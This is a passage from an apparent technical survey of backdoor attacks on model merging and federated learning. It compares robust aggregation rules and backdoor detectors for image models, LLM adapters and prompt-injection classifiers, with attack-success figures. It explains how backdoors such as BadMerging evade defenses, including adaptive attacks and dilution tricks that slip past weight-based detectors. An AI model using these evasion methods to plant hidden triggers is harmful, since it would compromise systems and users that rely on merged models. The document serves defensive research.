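A value of 1 allows an error as long as the honest average, so a rule could return a vector of zeros and still meet its guarantee. The merged model would then be the base model. Only the trimmed mean in a same-task merge of ten models has a value below 1, and even there the error can be almost three quarters as long as the honest average.

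When the task vectors come from different tasks, the guarantees are not useful. A better rule would not help much, because the limit for any rule is 0.72 or 0.82. When honest contributions differ this much, no rule that uses only the vectors can reliably tell an attacker from an honest contributor with an unusual skill.

These bounds are worst cases, and actual errors may be much smaller. They also assume that the defender chose f correctly, so they don't apply if there are two attackers and f = 1.

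### A small error can still leave a backdoor

Even a tight bound on the distance between the merged weights and the honest average would not show whether a backdoor survives. The attack success rate depends on how the model responds to triggered inputs, and a weight change of a given size can affect that response very little or a great deal, depending on its direction.

An attacker may need to move the merged model only a short distance. Suppose one of the ten task vectors in a same-task merge is malicious, with the same length as the others but at right angles to all of them, which probably overstates how different it is. Plain averaging then gives a result that is a squared distance of 0.016 from the honest average, less than 3% of the honest average's squared length. That error is a third of the tightest bound any rule could guarantee. Yet BadMerging still succeeded 84% of the time in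 a ten-model average on ImageNet100, where task vectors are about as similar as on CIFAR100.

Even an aggregation rule that always found the exact average of the honest models would not be enough to stop BadMerging. Such a rule would in effect leave out the attacker's model, and when Zhang and colleagues left that model out, BadMerging's trigger still worked on 96% of pictures.

The first guarantees for federated learning defenses concerned convergence, meaning that training eventually settles down. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) points out that this is the wrong target, since training can settle on a useless model. Fang and colleagues add that many guarantees describe how the error shrinks as the data grow but ignore constant factors, which can be large in practice. Their attack, which aims to ruin a model rather than plant a backdoor, raised the error rate of a digit classifier trained with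 Krum from 11% to 75%.

### Tests in federated learning

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared backdoor attacks and defenses under the same conditions, because earlier studies had used incompatible settings and sometimes faulty code. In its main image test, 100 clients trained a model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Ten clients took part in each round, and the attacker controlled 10% of all clients. The attack started after the shared model had converged, and it lasted 300 rounds.

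The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, over the last 30 rounds of the attack. In the first three attacks, malicious clients attack every time the server picks them. One of these attacks uses a fixed patch, while the other two, A3FL and IBA, optimize their triggers against the shared model. In the last column, the malicious clients attack in a single round and enlarge their updates. The Multi-Krum cell in that column is empty because Dao and colleagues did not report a result.

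| Rule | Fixed patch | A3FL | IBA | Fixed patch, one round, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 58.2 | 96.9 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 98.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| Geometric median | 81.0 | 99.4 | 100 | 23.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 31.9 | 100 | 75.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 60.5 | 100 | |

The trimmed mean nearly eliminated the attack that used enlarged updates, but it did worse than averaging against repeated attacks that used the same patch in ordinary-sized updates. Dao and colleagues explain that the repeated attacks poison only part of each client's data, so the malicious updates barely differ from honest ones. Krum resisted the repeated patch attack but failed against the enlarged updates, which were far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum treated them as the main group. In a merge, several uploads from one attacker could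 produce the same effect.

The IBA results matter most for merging. None of the rules in the table reduced IBA's success rate. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, IBA succeeded at least 99.5% of the time under Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, compared with 97.6% under averaging. Dao and colleagues found that triggers of this type could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. BadMerging starts from the same kind of weakness, which robust rules do not repair.

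Multi-Krum's figures also slightly overstate how well it would work for a defender who merges downloaded models, because Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round. Such a defender would have to guess that number.

Krum looks better in two other federated studies, where the attackers did not design their updates to get past it. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) used four clients, about as many as a typical merge has contributors. A backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time with averaging, 49.8% with the trimmed mean or the median, and 6.4% with Krum. The trimmed mean and the median gave identical results because dropping the highest and lowest of four values leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. Krum did well although its original guarantee needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker.

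*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tested language models. Krum kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as most clients were clean, and lowered main-task accuracy by 1% to 2%. With a defense that applied the median to a mix of real and synthetic updates, the success rate rose as the share of poisoned clients grew.

An adaptive attack designed for these rules removes most of this advantage. In *Bypassing Krum* (2026), an ordinary enlarged backdoor succeeded 7.9% of the time against Krum and 5.4% against Multi-Krum, but the adaptive attack reached 100% and 99.7%.

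All of these experiments used clients that shared a task and trained over many rounds, so they are closest to a same-task merge. They support using Krum or Multi-Krum in same-task merges against a careless attacker, but they provide very little evidence about different-task merges.

Robust rules can also lower accuracy when nobody attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word-prediction model with a median-based rule and no attacker, and it was much less accurate than a model trained with averaging. The median discards much of what is unusual about each person's data, and it would probably discard more when merging models trained for different tasks.

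Some researchers already merge models with a robust rule for reasons other than security. *Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging* (2025) combines models that several medical sites trained to detect heart defects in fetal ultrasound videos. To limit interference between sites, it computes the geometric median of the models and gives each site less weight the farther its model is from that point. A common center makes sense here because the models were all trained for the same task.

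### Mixing neighbors before applying the rule

Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbor mixing for clients whose data differ widely. It is a step that comes before the robust rule:

1. For each vector, find its n − f nearest vectors, counting itself.
2. Replace the vector with their average.
3. Apply Krum, the trimmed mean or another rule to the n averages.

Each average combines several contributors' changes, so the averages to which the rule is applied resemble one another more than the original vectors did.

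Allouah and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. Each worker's data covered the digits very unevenly. The table gives the accuracy in percent under the most damaging of five attacks. Without attackers, the accuracy was 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With nearest-neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 70.1 |
| Median | 19.5 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 79.0 |
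| Geometric median | 57.9 | 75.3 |

With Krum alone, the model did no better than random guessing among ten digits. Mixing made every rule far more reliable, but these attacks were designed to ruin the model, and Allouah and colleagues did not test backdoors.

Their theorem says that mixing changes κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). This bound is much lower when there are many contributors for each attacker, but not in a small merge. With one attacker among ten models, the bound for Krum rises from 6.56 to 6.72, and with one among six it rises from 7.29 to 13.3. With one attacker, Krum's bound improves only when there are at least eleven models. Mixing may still help in smaller groups, as it did with 17 workers and four attackers, even though the bound doesn't improve in that case either.

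In a different-task merge, mixing would at least stop the trimmed mean from erasing skills. With six models and f = 1, each vector's group contains five of the six, so almost every average includes a fifth of the satellite-image contributor's change. At the weight from the earlier example, most of the averages would be about 0.18 or 0.19, and trimming would not remove that value.

But it would preserve the attacker's changes in the same way. All the original vectors are about equally far apart, so the longest is usually the one that most groups leave out. The result is close to a plain average of the other five, so the only protection against a backdoor is dilution, which BadMerging survives. If the longest vector belongs to an honest contributor, the merge also loses that contributor's skill.

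### Voting on the sign of each change

The sign election in TIES somewhat resembles a robust rule such as the median. With an odd number of contributors, the median is positive exactly when more than half of the values are positive. But the median counts each contributor equally, while TIES gives larger changes more weight.

Suppose five honest contributors each raise a weight by 0.2, an attacker lowers it by 1.2, and all six changes survive TIES's trimming step. The positive changes total 1.0, which is less than the attacker's 1.2, so TIES chooses the negative sign, discards the five honest changes and keeps −1.2. The median would be 0.2, and a plain average would be −0.03. A single contributor can therefore override any majority in TIES with a large enough change, so TIES offers no guarantee against even one attacker.

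TIES weights votes by size, which is useful when merging models trained for different tasks. It would keep the full 0.9 change at the weight where only the satellite-image contributor made a large change, while the trimmed mean would leave 0.01. Weighting votes by size also protects a backdoor that only one contributor has, and the BadMerging attack succeeded slightly more often under TIES than under task arithmetic.

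The attack in *RogueMerge* also worked on language models across six merging methods, including TIES. The paper's explanation is that these methods resolve conflicts differently but all try to keep the weights that matter for what each model does, and the attack is hidden in those weights.

Federated learning has its own versions of sign voting. Robust learning rate, a defense in BackFed, counts how many clients agree on the direction of each change and reverses it when too few agree. It was the only aggregation rule there that weakened IBA, cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to 61% on CIFAR-10 and from 98% to 74% on handwritten characters. Dao and colleagues suspect that reversing the changes breaks the link between the target class and the features the trigger imitates. The protection was inconsistent, though, and IBA still reached 100% in at least one round on CIFAR-10.

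*FedSECA* (2025) brings sign election, the idea behind TIES, to federated learning. It gives more weight to clients whose signs often agree with other clients' signs, so an attacker can no longer win a vote just by sending larger numbers. It then combines only the changes that match the elected sign.

Both defenses depend on honest contributors agreeing on the sign of each weight's change. If the entries of task vectors were normally distributed, two contributors with a similarity of 0.56 would agree on about 69% of weights. At 0.042 they would agree on 51%, barely above chance. In a different-task merge with six contributors, a rule that required five matching signs would reverse the change at more than three quarters of the weights, even if all six were honest. FedSECA's weighting would also barely distinguish attackers from honest contributors, because the signs of both would match the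 others' about equally often.

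## Clipping, clustering and trust scores

Some federated defenses replace the average with a rule such as the trimmed mean or the median. Others keep the average but first shrink, reweight or discard individual contributions. Most of these also need only the weights, so anyone can apply them to task vectors. How well they would work depends on whether a malicious task vector stands out by its length, its direction or its similarity to others.

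### Norm clipping

Model replacement produces an unusually long update. The length, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In norm clipping, the server sets a maximum length M and shrinks any longer update to M without changing its direction. Applied to a task vector, this gives

Δθ_i / max(1, ‖Δθ_i‖ / M)

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on digits handwritten by 3,383 people. Thirty clients took part in each round, one of them malicious, and the attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of M = 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but M = 5 did not stop it.

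Clipping worked because this attacker needed a long update. With 30 clients, each update gets about 1/30 of the weight, so an update of length 3 moves the shared model by only 0.1. A merge at λ = 0.3 gives a contributor's update nine times that weight, so the contributor has less need to enlarge it.

Suppose a defender merges six models at λ = 0.3 and clips every task vector to the median length. The five honest task vectors have length 1, so the median is 1. The table shows the effective coefficient on the attacker's original, unenlarged task vector.

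| Malicious task vector | Length | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Three times as long | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Clipping removes the attacker's gain from tripling the vector. An ordinary backdoor such as BadNets would probably survive the merge at a coefficient of 0.9 but would mostly fail at 0.3. However, BadMerging works at 0.3, and clipping does nothing to a malicious task vector of ordinary length. Setting the threshold M below the median length would not help. If all six vectors have length 1, clipping them to 0.5 is the same as halving λ, which weakens the honest skills as much as the backdoor.

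The long vector might also come from an honest contributor who trained for longer, and clipping would then cut that contributor's change to a third. This may not hurt the merge, because Tao and colleagues found that merges usually work better when all contributors train with the same settings. Clipping is therefore a low-risk precaution, provided the defender compares each model only with others fine-tuned by the same method. Adapters change a model far less than full fine-tuning does, so clipping to a median taken over fully fine-tuned models would leave an adapter untouched even if the attacker had used LoBAM to enlarge its backdoor several times.

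### Adding noise

Sun and colleagues also added a small random number to every weight after clipping. At M = 5, where clipping alone had failed, the noise weakened the backdoor without hurting accuracy much. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated and extended these experiments. In one test, clipping left an attack success rate of 26%, and adding noise lowered it to 14%. The defenses were less effective on text. On a collection of tweets, the attack success rate was 43% with clipping and about 35% with added noise, while on Reddit comments it was 60% to 70% with clipping alone. Bagdasaryan and colleagues could stop their own backdoor with tight clipping and strong noise, but the model's accuracy on its main task fell sharply.

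Adding noise works less well for merging than clipping does. In federated learning, clients train the noisy model further in the next round, which can repair some of the damage, but no such training follows a merge. Noise also adds up over many weights. If the noise on each weight has standard deviation σ, its total length over d weights is about σ√d. For a model with 100 million weights, √d is 10,000, so if σ is one ten-thousandth of a task vector's length, the noise is about as long as the task vector. Such noise is almost at right angles to every task vector, so it is no more likely to cancel the backdoor than the legitimate skills.

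### Penalizing contributors who are too alike

Krum favors contributors who resemble one another. FoolsGold, the defense in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, penalizes them. The reasoning is that one attacker with many accounts will send similar updates from all of them, while honest clients with different data will not. It works in four steps:

1. Add up each client's updates over all rounds so far, and compute the cosine similarity between every two of these sums.
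2. For each client i, find v_i, the highest similarity to any other client. An adjustment lowers this value for honest clients who happen to resemble an attacker.
3. Divide 1 − v_i by the largest such value among the clients. The result, a_i, is 1 for the most unusual client.
4. Give the client the weight ln(a_i / (1 − a_i)) + 0.5, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

FoolsGold needs no limit on the number of attackers. In one test it prevented an attack by 990 fake clients against 10 honest ones. It did worst against a single malicious client, because there were no other attackers for that client to resemble.

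A task vector already adds up all of a contributor's training steps, so the missing rounds matter little. Different-task merges also fit the main assumption well, since honest task vectors have an average similarity of only about 0.04. If every other pair of models had that similarity, two copies of the same malicious model would each get a weight of 0. The formula reduces a contributor's weight once its similarity to another exceeds about 0.40. This would protect against someone who uploads one malicious model under several names, but a lone BadMerging model would keep its full weight.

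In a same-task merge, FoolsGold could increase an attacker's influence. If nine honest task vectors have a similarity of 0.56 to one another and one malicious vector is at right angles to all of them, the honest contributors each get a weight of 0.26 and the attacker gets 1. This is an extreme case, because a malicious model that also performs the task would resemble the others more. If its similarity to them were 0.40, all ten weights would be close to 1, and FoolsGold would have almost no effect.

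For deep networks, FoolsGold compares only the final layer, which produces the class scores. CLIP contributors don't train such a layer, so a defender would have to choose other weights to compare, without any tests to guide the choice. The FoolsGold paper recommends adding Multi-Krum to catch single attackers, but Multi-Krum is unreliable when honest contributors have different tasks.

### Clustering by angle

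Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine a filter with clipping and noise:

1. Measure the angle between every two contributions. Use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together, to find a cluster that contains more than half of the contributors, and discard everyone outside it.
2. Clip the remaining updates to the median length. The median includes the discarded updates, so that wrongly discarding honest clients doesn't distort it.
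3. Average the clipped updates and add noise in proportion to the median length.

The table compares FLAME with other defenses against an attack that keeps malicious models close to honest ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then accuracy on the main task, in percent. Word prediction is hard, so 22.7% accuracy is normal for that task without an attack.

| Defense | Word prediction | CIFAR-10 | Network intrusion detection |
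|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Krum | 100 / 9.6 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 84.0 |
| Median | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
| FoolsGold | 0 / 22.5 | 100 / 52.3 | 100 / 99.2 |
| Clipping and noise | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

FoolsGold worked only for word prediction, where the clients' data differed most. FLAME stopped the attack on all three tasks with almost no loss of accuracy. It needed much less noise because it filtered and clipped the updates first. In an intrusion-detection test with 40 malicious clients out of 100, removing the backdoor with noise alone took so much noise that accuracy fell to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, a tenth as much noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

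The filter is less dependable than these results suggest. When the attackers made their models more similar to honest ones, the filter alone caught none of them and the backdoor succeeded every time. The complete defense still reduced the success rate to zero, although it caught fewer than 6% of the malicious models. The filter also missed malicious models when honest clients had very different data, but the attack still failed. In both cases clipping and noise stopped the attack over many rounds, whereas a merge applies each only once.

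A defender would also have to decide which angles to measure. Nguyen and colleagues write about angles between updates, but their algorithm compares whole models. Contributors to a merge share the same base weights, which make up most of each model, so the angles between whole models are tiny. These angles depend almost entirely on the distances between task vectors, so a long task vector stands out. Angles between the task vectors themselves don't depend on the vectors' lengths.

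In a different-task merge, neither choice makes the malicious model much easier for the filter to detect. Task vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.042, which puts two of them about 88 degrees apart, whoever supplied them. Small differences would decide whether the algorithm keeps all six models, including the malicious one, or discards some honest ones. If four of the six models dealt with various kinds of handwriting, they might form the majority cluster, and the filter would discard the satellite-image model because it differs from them.

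A same-task merge is more promising, because honest models are only about 56 degrees apart and can form a cluster. But a malicious model that has learned the task may fall inside that cluster. Nguyen and colleagues also confirmed in tests that FLAME stops working once malicious clients outnumber honest ones, and a defender can't rule out a malicious majority among public uploads.

### Checking directions and signs

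AlignIns, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025), looks for malicious updates that are close to honest ones overall but differ in detail. According to the paper, it outperformed the best earlier defenses against several advanced attacks. Biswas and colleagues, who tested it on language-model adapters, describe the calculation:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between each update and the current shared model.
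2. Take the largest 30% of each update's entries and compute the share whose sign matches the majority sign across all clients.
3. For each of these two measures, divide a client's distance from the median by the standard deviation. Discard the client if either result exceeds a cutoff, normally 1.
4. Clip the remaining updates to their median length and average them.

In a merge, the base model would take the place of the current shared model. The third step is the problem because it compares contributors only with one another. Suppose six honest contributors to a different-task merge have sign agreements of 48%, 49%, 50%, 50%, 51% and 52%. These differences are meaningless, but the standard deviation is only 1.3 points. The models at 48% and 52% are 2 points from the median, or 1.5 standard deviations, so AlignIns discards both, even though the model at 52% agrees with the majority more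 than any other.

The value farthest from the median is always at least one standard deviation away, so a cutoff of 1 rejects at least one participant in almost every group, even when all of them are honest.

The experiments by Biswas and colleagues are the closest direct evidence on the downsides of this. In their network of 16 nodes, one of them malicious, each node exchanged adapters with three neighbors for 24 rounds. The nodes trained Llama 2 7B or Qwen3 8B to follow instructions, using one of two public datasets, Alpaca or Dolly, and the kinds of instruction varied between nodes. Each honest node multiplied out the two thin matrices in each adapter it received to get the actual weight changes, then applied AlignIns without the clipping. Because there was no shared model, it used its own adapter as the reference for direction.

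The table gives averages over three runs, in percent. The success rates are for the attacker's neighbors.

| Model and dataset | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, AlignIns | Malicious adapters rejected | Honest adapters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 48.2 | 23.0 | 75.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 53.0 | 0.4 | 92.1 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3, Alpaca | 62.6 | 1.1 | 96.8 | 35.0 |
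| Qwen3, Dolly | 60.0 | 0.2 | 96.3 | 35.7 |

AlignIns rejected over a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the malicious ones, but it still stopped the attack in three of the four settings. The 23.0% in the first row comes mostly from one run, in which the worst-affected honest node refused every request that contained the trigger. In the other two runs, no honest node ended above 5%.

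These nodes could tolerate the false alarms because later rounds made up for them, and the error on ordinary text rose by less than 2%. In a merge of models trained for different tasks, losing a third of the honest models would mean losing about a third of the skills. Merging more models would not solve the problem of false alarms. When Biswas and colleagues recalculated the first round using the signs of 4, about 10 or all 16 adapters, AlignIns rejected between 48% and 60% of the honest ones.

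The comparison has limits. Biswas and colleagues adapted AlignIns to a setting it wasn't designed for, and used it as the baseline for their own defense, CHORUS, which tests how adapters behave instead of comparing their weights. A higher cutoff would reject fewer honest adapters but would presumably miss more malicious ones. All the nodes were learning the same general task, so honest adapters from contributors with unrelated tasks would probably be even harder to tell from malicious ones.

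### Scoring contributors against trusted data

The defenses above have no independent standard of what an honest contribution looks like. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server one. It collects a small clean dataset, 100 examples in most of their tests, and trains on it each round as a client would. The resulting update, g_0, is the reference. A client's update g_i gets a trust score equal to its cosine similarity with the reference, or zero if the similarity is negative:

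s_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g_0))

The server then rescales every update to the length of g_0 and takes the average weighted by trust score:

g = Σ s_i (‖g_0‖ / ‖g_i‖) g_i / Σ s_i

Rescaling removes the advantage of a long update, as clipping does, but it also lengthens short ones.

When 20% of clients were malicious and enlarged their updates, the backdoor succeeded at most 3% of the time against FLTrust on each of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 100% of the time with averaging, 96% with the trimmed mean or the median, 7% with Krum and 2% with FLTrust. FLTrust also withstood an adaptive attack, in one test with 60% of clients malicious, but that attack was designed to reduce the model's accuracy, not to plant a backdoor.

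The trusted data has to resemble the data for the task as a whole, but it doesn't have to be enough to train a good model. On one version of the handwritten-digit task, a model trained only on the server's data had a 21% error rate, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

In a same-task merge, the defender would make the reference task vector by fine-tuning the base model on trusted examples of that task. Suppose five honest contributors submit task vectors that each have a similarity of 0.56 to the reference, and one attacker submits a harmful one. The attacker's task vector is the sum of a useful part like the honest vectors and a backdoor vector of equal length, at right angles to both the useful part and the reference. Its similarity to the reference is then 0.40, and its share of the average falls from 16.7% to 12.4%. Rescaling also shrinks the attacker's vector, so the backdoor's coefficient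 ends up at about 0.09, roughly half of what plain averaging would give.

That would weaken an ordinary backdoor further, but it may not stop BadMerging, which still worked at λ = 0.1 in some of the same-task merges by Pawlak and colleagues.

A single reference fails when the tasks are unrelated. Suppose the defender's trusted data consists of traffic-sign pictures, and only one of the six models being merged was trained for traffic signs. That model has a similarity of 0.56 to the reference, and the other five have about 0.04 each. The traffic-sign model therefore gets 73% of the weight, and each of the others gets about 5%. The merged model would lose most of what the other five contributors added, because the scores measure relevance to traffic signs, not honesty. If the traffic-sign model were malicious, FLTrust would give the attacker's model most of the weight.

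A defender with trusted data for all six tasks could train one reference model on the mixture. If this reference resembled the sum of the six task vectors, each honest model would have a similarity of about 0.45 to it, and the merged model would keep every skill. But a malicious model that performs its own task well would score nearly as high. Also, people often merge downloaded models because they lack data for some of the tasks.

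Including the reference in the merge may also be useful, because a clean task vector for the attacked task can help repair the base model's weakness. This would need testing, since Cao and colleagues found that including the server's update in the average made FLTrust less accurate and left it open to their adaptive attack. A reference trained on only 100 examples might also repair very little.

### Pairing filters with removal

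In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these defenses work well only against some sizes of malicious change. Clipping, clustering and robust aggregation rules work best when a malicious update differs a lot from the honest ones. Removal methods, which alter the model after aggregation to erase a backdoor, work best when the difference is small, because there is less to undo. An attacker who knows the defense can choose a size of change that it handles badly, so Fenaux and colleagues recommend combining one defense of each kind. They think FLAME, even with its three components, is still vulnerable to many attackers who each make a small change.

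The experiments used 20 clients training on CIFAR-10. The attackers knew the defense and saw every honest update before sending their own. To remove the backdoor, the shared model was fine-tuned on 2,000 clean examples, fewer than the average client had. The table shows how many malicious clients it took to push the attack success rate above 50%, in tests with up to eight.

| Defense | On its own | With fine-tuning added |
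|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1 | |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 |
| Median of means (the median of several group averages) | 2 | 2 |

Two malicious clients barely defeated FLAME, with an attack success rate of 55.6%, and eight raised the rate to 98.3%. In other tests, FLAME failed at four malicious clients when the data was unevenly distributed and at eight on handwritten digits. Fenaux and colleagues also designed attacks on AlignIns and on FoolsGold combined with Krum, but did not run them.

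Adding fine-tuning to FLAME kept the backdoor's success rate at 13.7% even with eight attackers. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for FLAME alone under the same attack. Adding fine-tuning is not guaranteed to help, since it did not raise the number of attackers that median of means could withstand.

An attacker who targets a merge is weaker than this one because they usually can't see the honest task vectors and get only one attempt. But BadMerging hardly depends on seeing those vectors or making repeated attempts, so the case for a removal step is at least as strong in merging.

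## Testing models for hidden behavior before and after merging

Defenses that compare weights struggle when honest contributors' weights differ from one another as much as from an attacker's. A defender can instead run the models and check their outputs. Choosing the inputs is difficult, because a backdoored model behaves normally unless the input contains its trigger.

### Searching image models for a trigger

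For each class, Neural Cleanse, an early detector for image classifiers, looks for the smallest patch that makes a model assign any picture to that class. A backdoor's target class should need an unusually small patch, because the attacker has trained a shortcut to it. The detector's anomaly index measures how far a class's patch size is from the median, and the detector flags values above 2.

For each class, a newer detector called MM-BD searches for the input that gives that class its largest lead over the others. A backdoor tends to make the target class's lead exceptionally large. MM-BD computes a p-value, the probability of such an extreme lead in a clean model, and flags the model if the p-value is below 0.05.

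Zhang and colleagues tested both detectors on BadMerging. They ran them on the task under attack, which a real defender would have to guess. The table gives the results for merged models.

| Detector and attacker's dataset | No backdoor | Target in attacker's task | Target in another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, CIFAR100 | 0.89 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| Neural Cleanse, ImageNet100 | 1.48 | 0.94 | 1.78 |
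| MM-BD, CIFAR100 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| MM-BD, ImageNet100 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Neither detector flagged the merged models or the attacker's models before merging. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index averaged 1.2 on the backdoored models. A lower threshold would not have separated backdoored merges from clean ones, because one clean merge scored 1.48 and one backdoored merge scored 0.94.

A likely reason is that BadMerging exploits a weakness in the base model. Zhang and colleagues chose target classes at random and still found effective patches, so many classes probably have such a patch before any attack. The target class would then differ little from the others.

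They also tested Scale-Up, a filter that multiplies a picture's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It missed 27% to 61% of triggered pictures at a setting that would reject about 10% of ordinary ones.

### Prompting language models and adapters

Neural Cleanse finds its patch by adjusting pixels a little at a time. Text doesn't allow this, and a language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far too many to try in every combination. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by making the model reproduce its own training data. Their scanner works in three steps:

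1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text under 510 different generation settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. Collect the fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable output.

The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal, and it recovered working triggers from a broad range of models. It also doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

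But not every backdoored model leaks its trigger. Biswas and colleagues trained an adapter under conditions that should have favored the scanner. The backdoor worked every time, yet the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of generated text.

A defender can also try likely triggers. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested this on adapters that detect prompt injections, which are texts with instructions meant to hijack an AI system. The trigger, a citation of an RFC (one of the numbered documents that define internet standards), made the adapter label an injection as benign.

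The detector puts 21 phrases in front of known injections. For each phrase, it records the share of injections that the adapter labels benign. It then computes the average share across phrases and the gap between the highest share and that average. For one clean adapter, the highest share was 2% and the average was close to zero. For one adapter with a strong backdoor, the highest share was 100% and the average was 30%, a gap of 70 points.

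The table shows how many of 30 backdoored adapters each measure detected with the threshold set to flag none of four clean adapters.

| Phrases tried | Caught by the gap | Caught by the average |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 30 | 30 |
| 20, without the trigger | 30 | 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 25 | 26 |

The strongest backdoors responded to almost any RFC citation, not just the exact trigger, and new citations that included a section number worked 96% of the time. Citations of other technical standards in the same format worked only 17% of the time. A defender therefore has to guess the right word as well as the right kind of phrase. When Lelle used a trigger made of common words, the backdoor responded to no other category of phrase in the set, and the gap was useless unless the defender happened to try something very close to the trigger.

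The task also made detection easier because it had only two labels and one harmful mistake to look for. With a hundred classes, a defender would have to check for a shift toward each one.

The behavior test transferred to a larger model. The gap threshold from a 1.5-billion-parameter model flagged all six backdoored adapters tested on a 7-billion-parameter model and did not flag the clean one. A weight-based measure that had perfectly separated the smaller adapters had an AUROC of only 65% on the larger ones, where 50% is guessing.

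*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy on adapters for three families of models, using a detector trained on adapters labeled clean or backdoored. Biswas and colleagues fitted the detector to their own adapters, and it caught an attacker who ignored everyone else's contributions. When the attacker averaged in adapters from honest neighbors, the detector caught none of 22 cases, even though the backdoor still worked every time. An attacker who merges a backdoor into a popular adapter before uploading it, as in LoRATK, might escape detection in the same way.

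Some detectors, such as *LoRAScan* (2026), run while the adapter is in use. LoRAScan monitors the narrow layer between an adapter's two matrices and rejects inputs that cause a sharp spike there. According to the paper, merging an adapter into the base model can dilute this signal. It is therefore better to run such a check on each adapter separately before merging.

### How CHORUS tests for planted refusals

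CHORUS, the defense by Biswas and colleagues, looks for side effects of a backdoor that appear without the real trigger. They designed it for decentralized training and for backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests. A node tests each adapter it receives as follows:

1. **Refusal probe.** The node writes a prompt with three sample questions and answers, followed by a new question. The third sample question and the new one both contain an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", and the third sample answer is a refusal. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one. The node tries 30 such prompts and flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of them.
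2. **Pooled vote.** All nodes that received the same adapter share their scores, and they reject it if more than half of the scores exceed 25%. A vote is safer than an average, because one dishonest node could shift an average with a false score.
3. **Search for memorized refusals.** The node repeats the prompt with a helpful answer in place of the sample refusal. Nothing in this prompt suggests refusing, so any refusal comes from the adapter's weights. The node looks for the adapter's most probable answers, keeps the wording that recurs, and shares it with the other receivers.
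4. **Comparison with its own adapter.** For each recurring string y, the node measures how much more probable y becomes when the prompt includes it as a sample answer. A clean adapter gives a strange refusal a low probability, so the example raises it a lot. An adapter that has memorized the refusal already gives it a high probability, so the example changes little.

The last step uses the ratio

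r(y) = Δ_received(y) / Δ_own(y)

where Δ is the average increase in the log-probability per token. The node rejects the adapter if r(y) is below 0.1 for any string. For the planted refusal in the main experiment, Δ was about 1.07 for a receiver's own adapter and −0.08 for the attacker's, so the ratio was −0.07. The node ignores stock phrases such as "Here is a", which every adapter has learned.

A node rejects an adapter that fails either test, and stops merging with a neighbor that fails repeatedly. Across four combinations of model and dataset, CHORUS reduced the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbors from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. The rate was as high as 1.7% even with an ideal defense that knew the attacker's identity, because clean models sometimes refuse too. CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters, while AlignIns rejected over a third.

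The probe does not depend on guessing the trigger. Biswas and colleagues tried it with six words, and even "the" separated the malicious adapter from honest ones, though less clearly.

The probe with voting caught 90.3% of malicious adapters on its own, and the string comparison caught 91.8%. Together they caught all of them, because they fail at different times. The string comparison misses some adapters in the first rounds, before the node has collected enough text. The probe weakens in later rounds, as the attacker's average score falls from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24. Biswas and colleagues think an example in the prompt affects the adapter less as the adapter memorizes the link between trigger and refusal.

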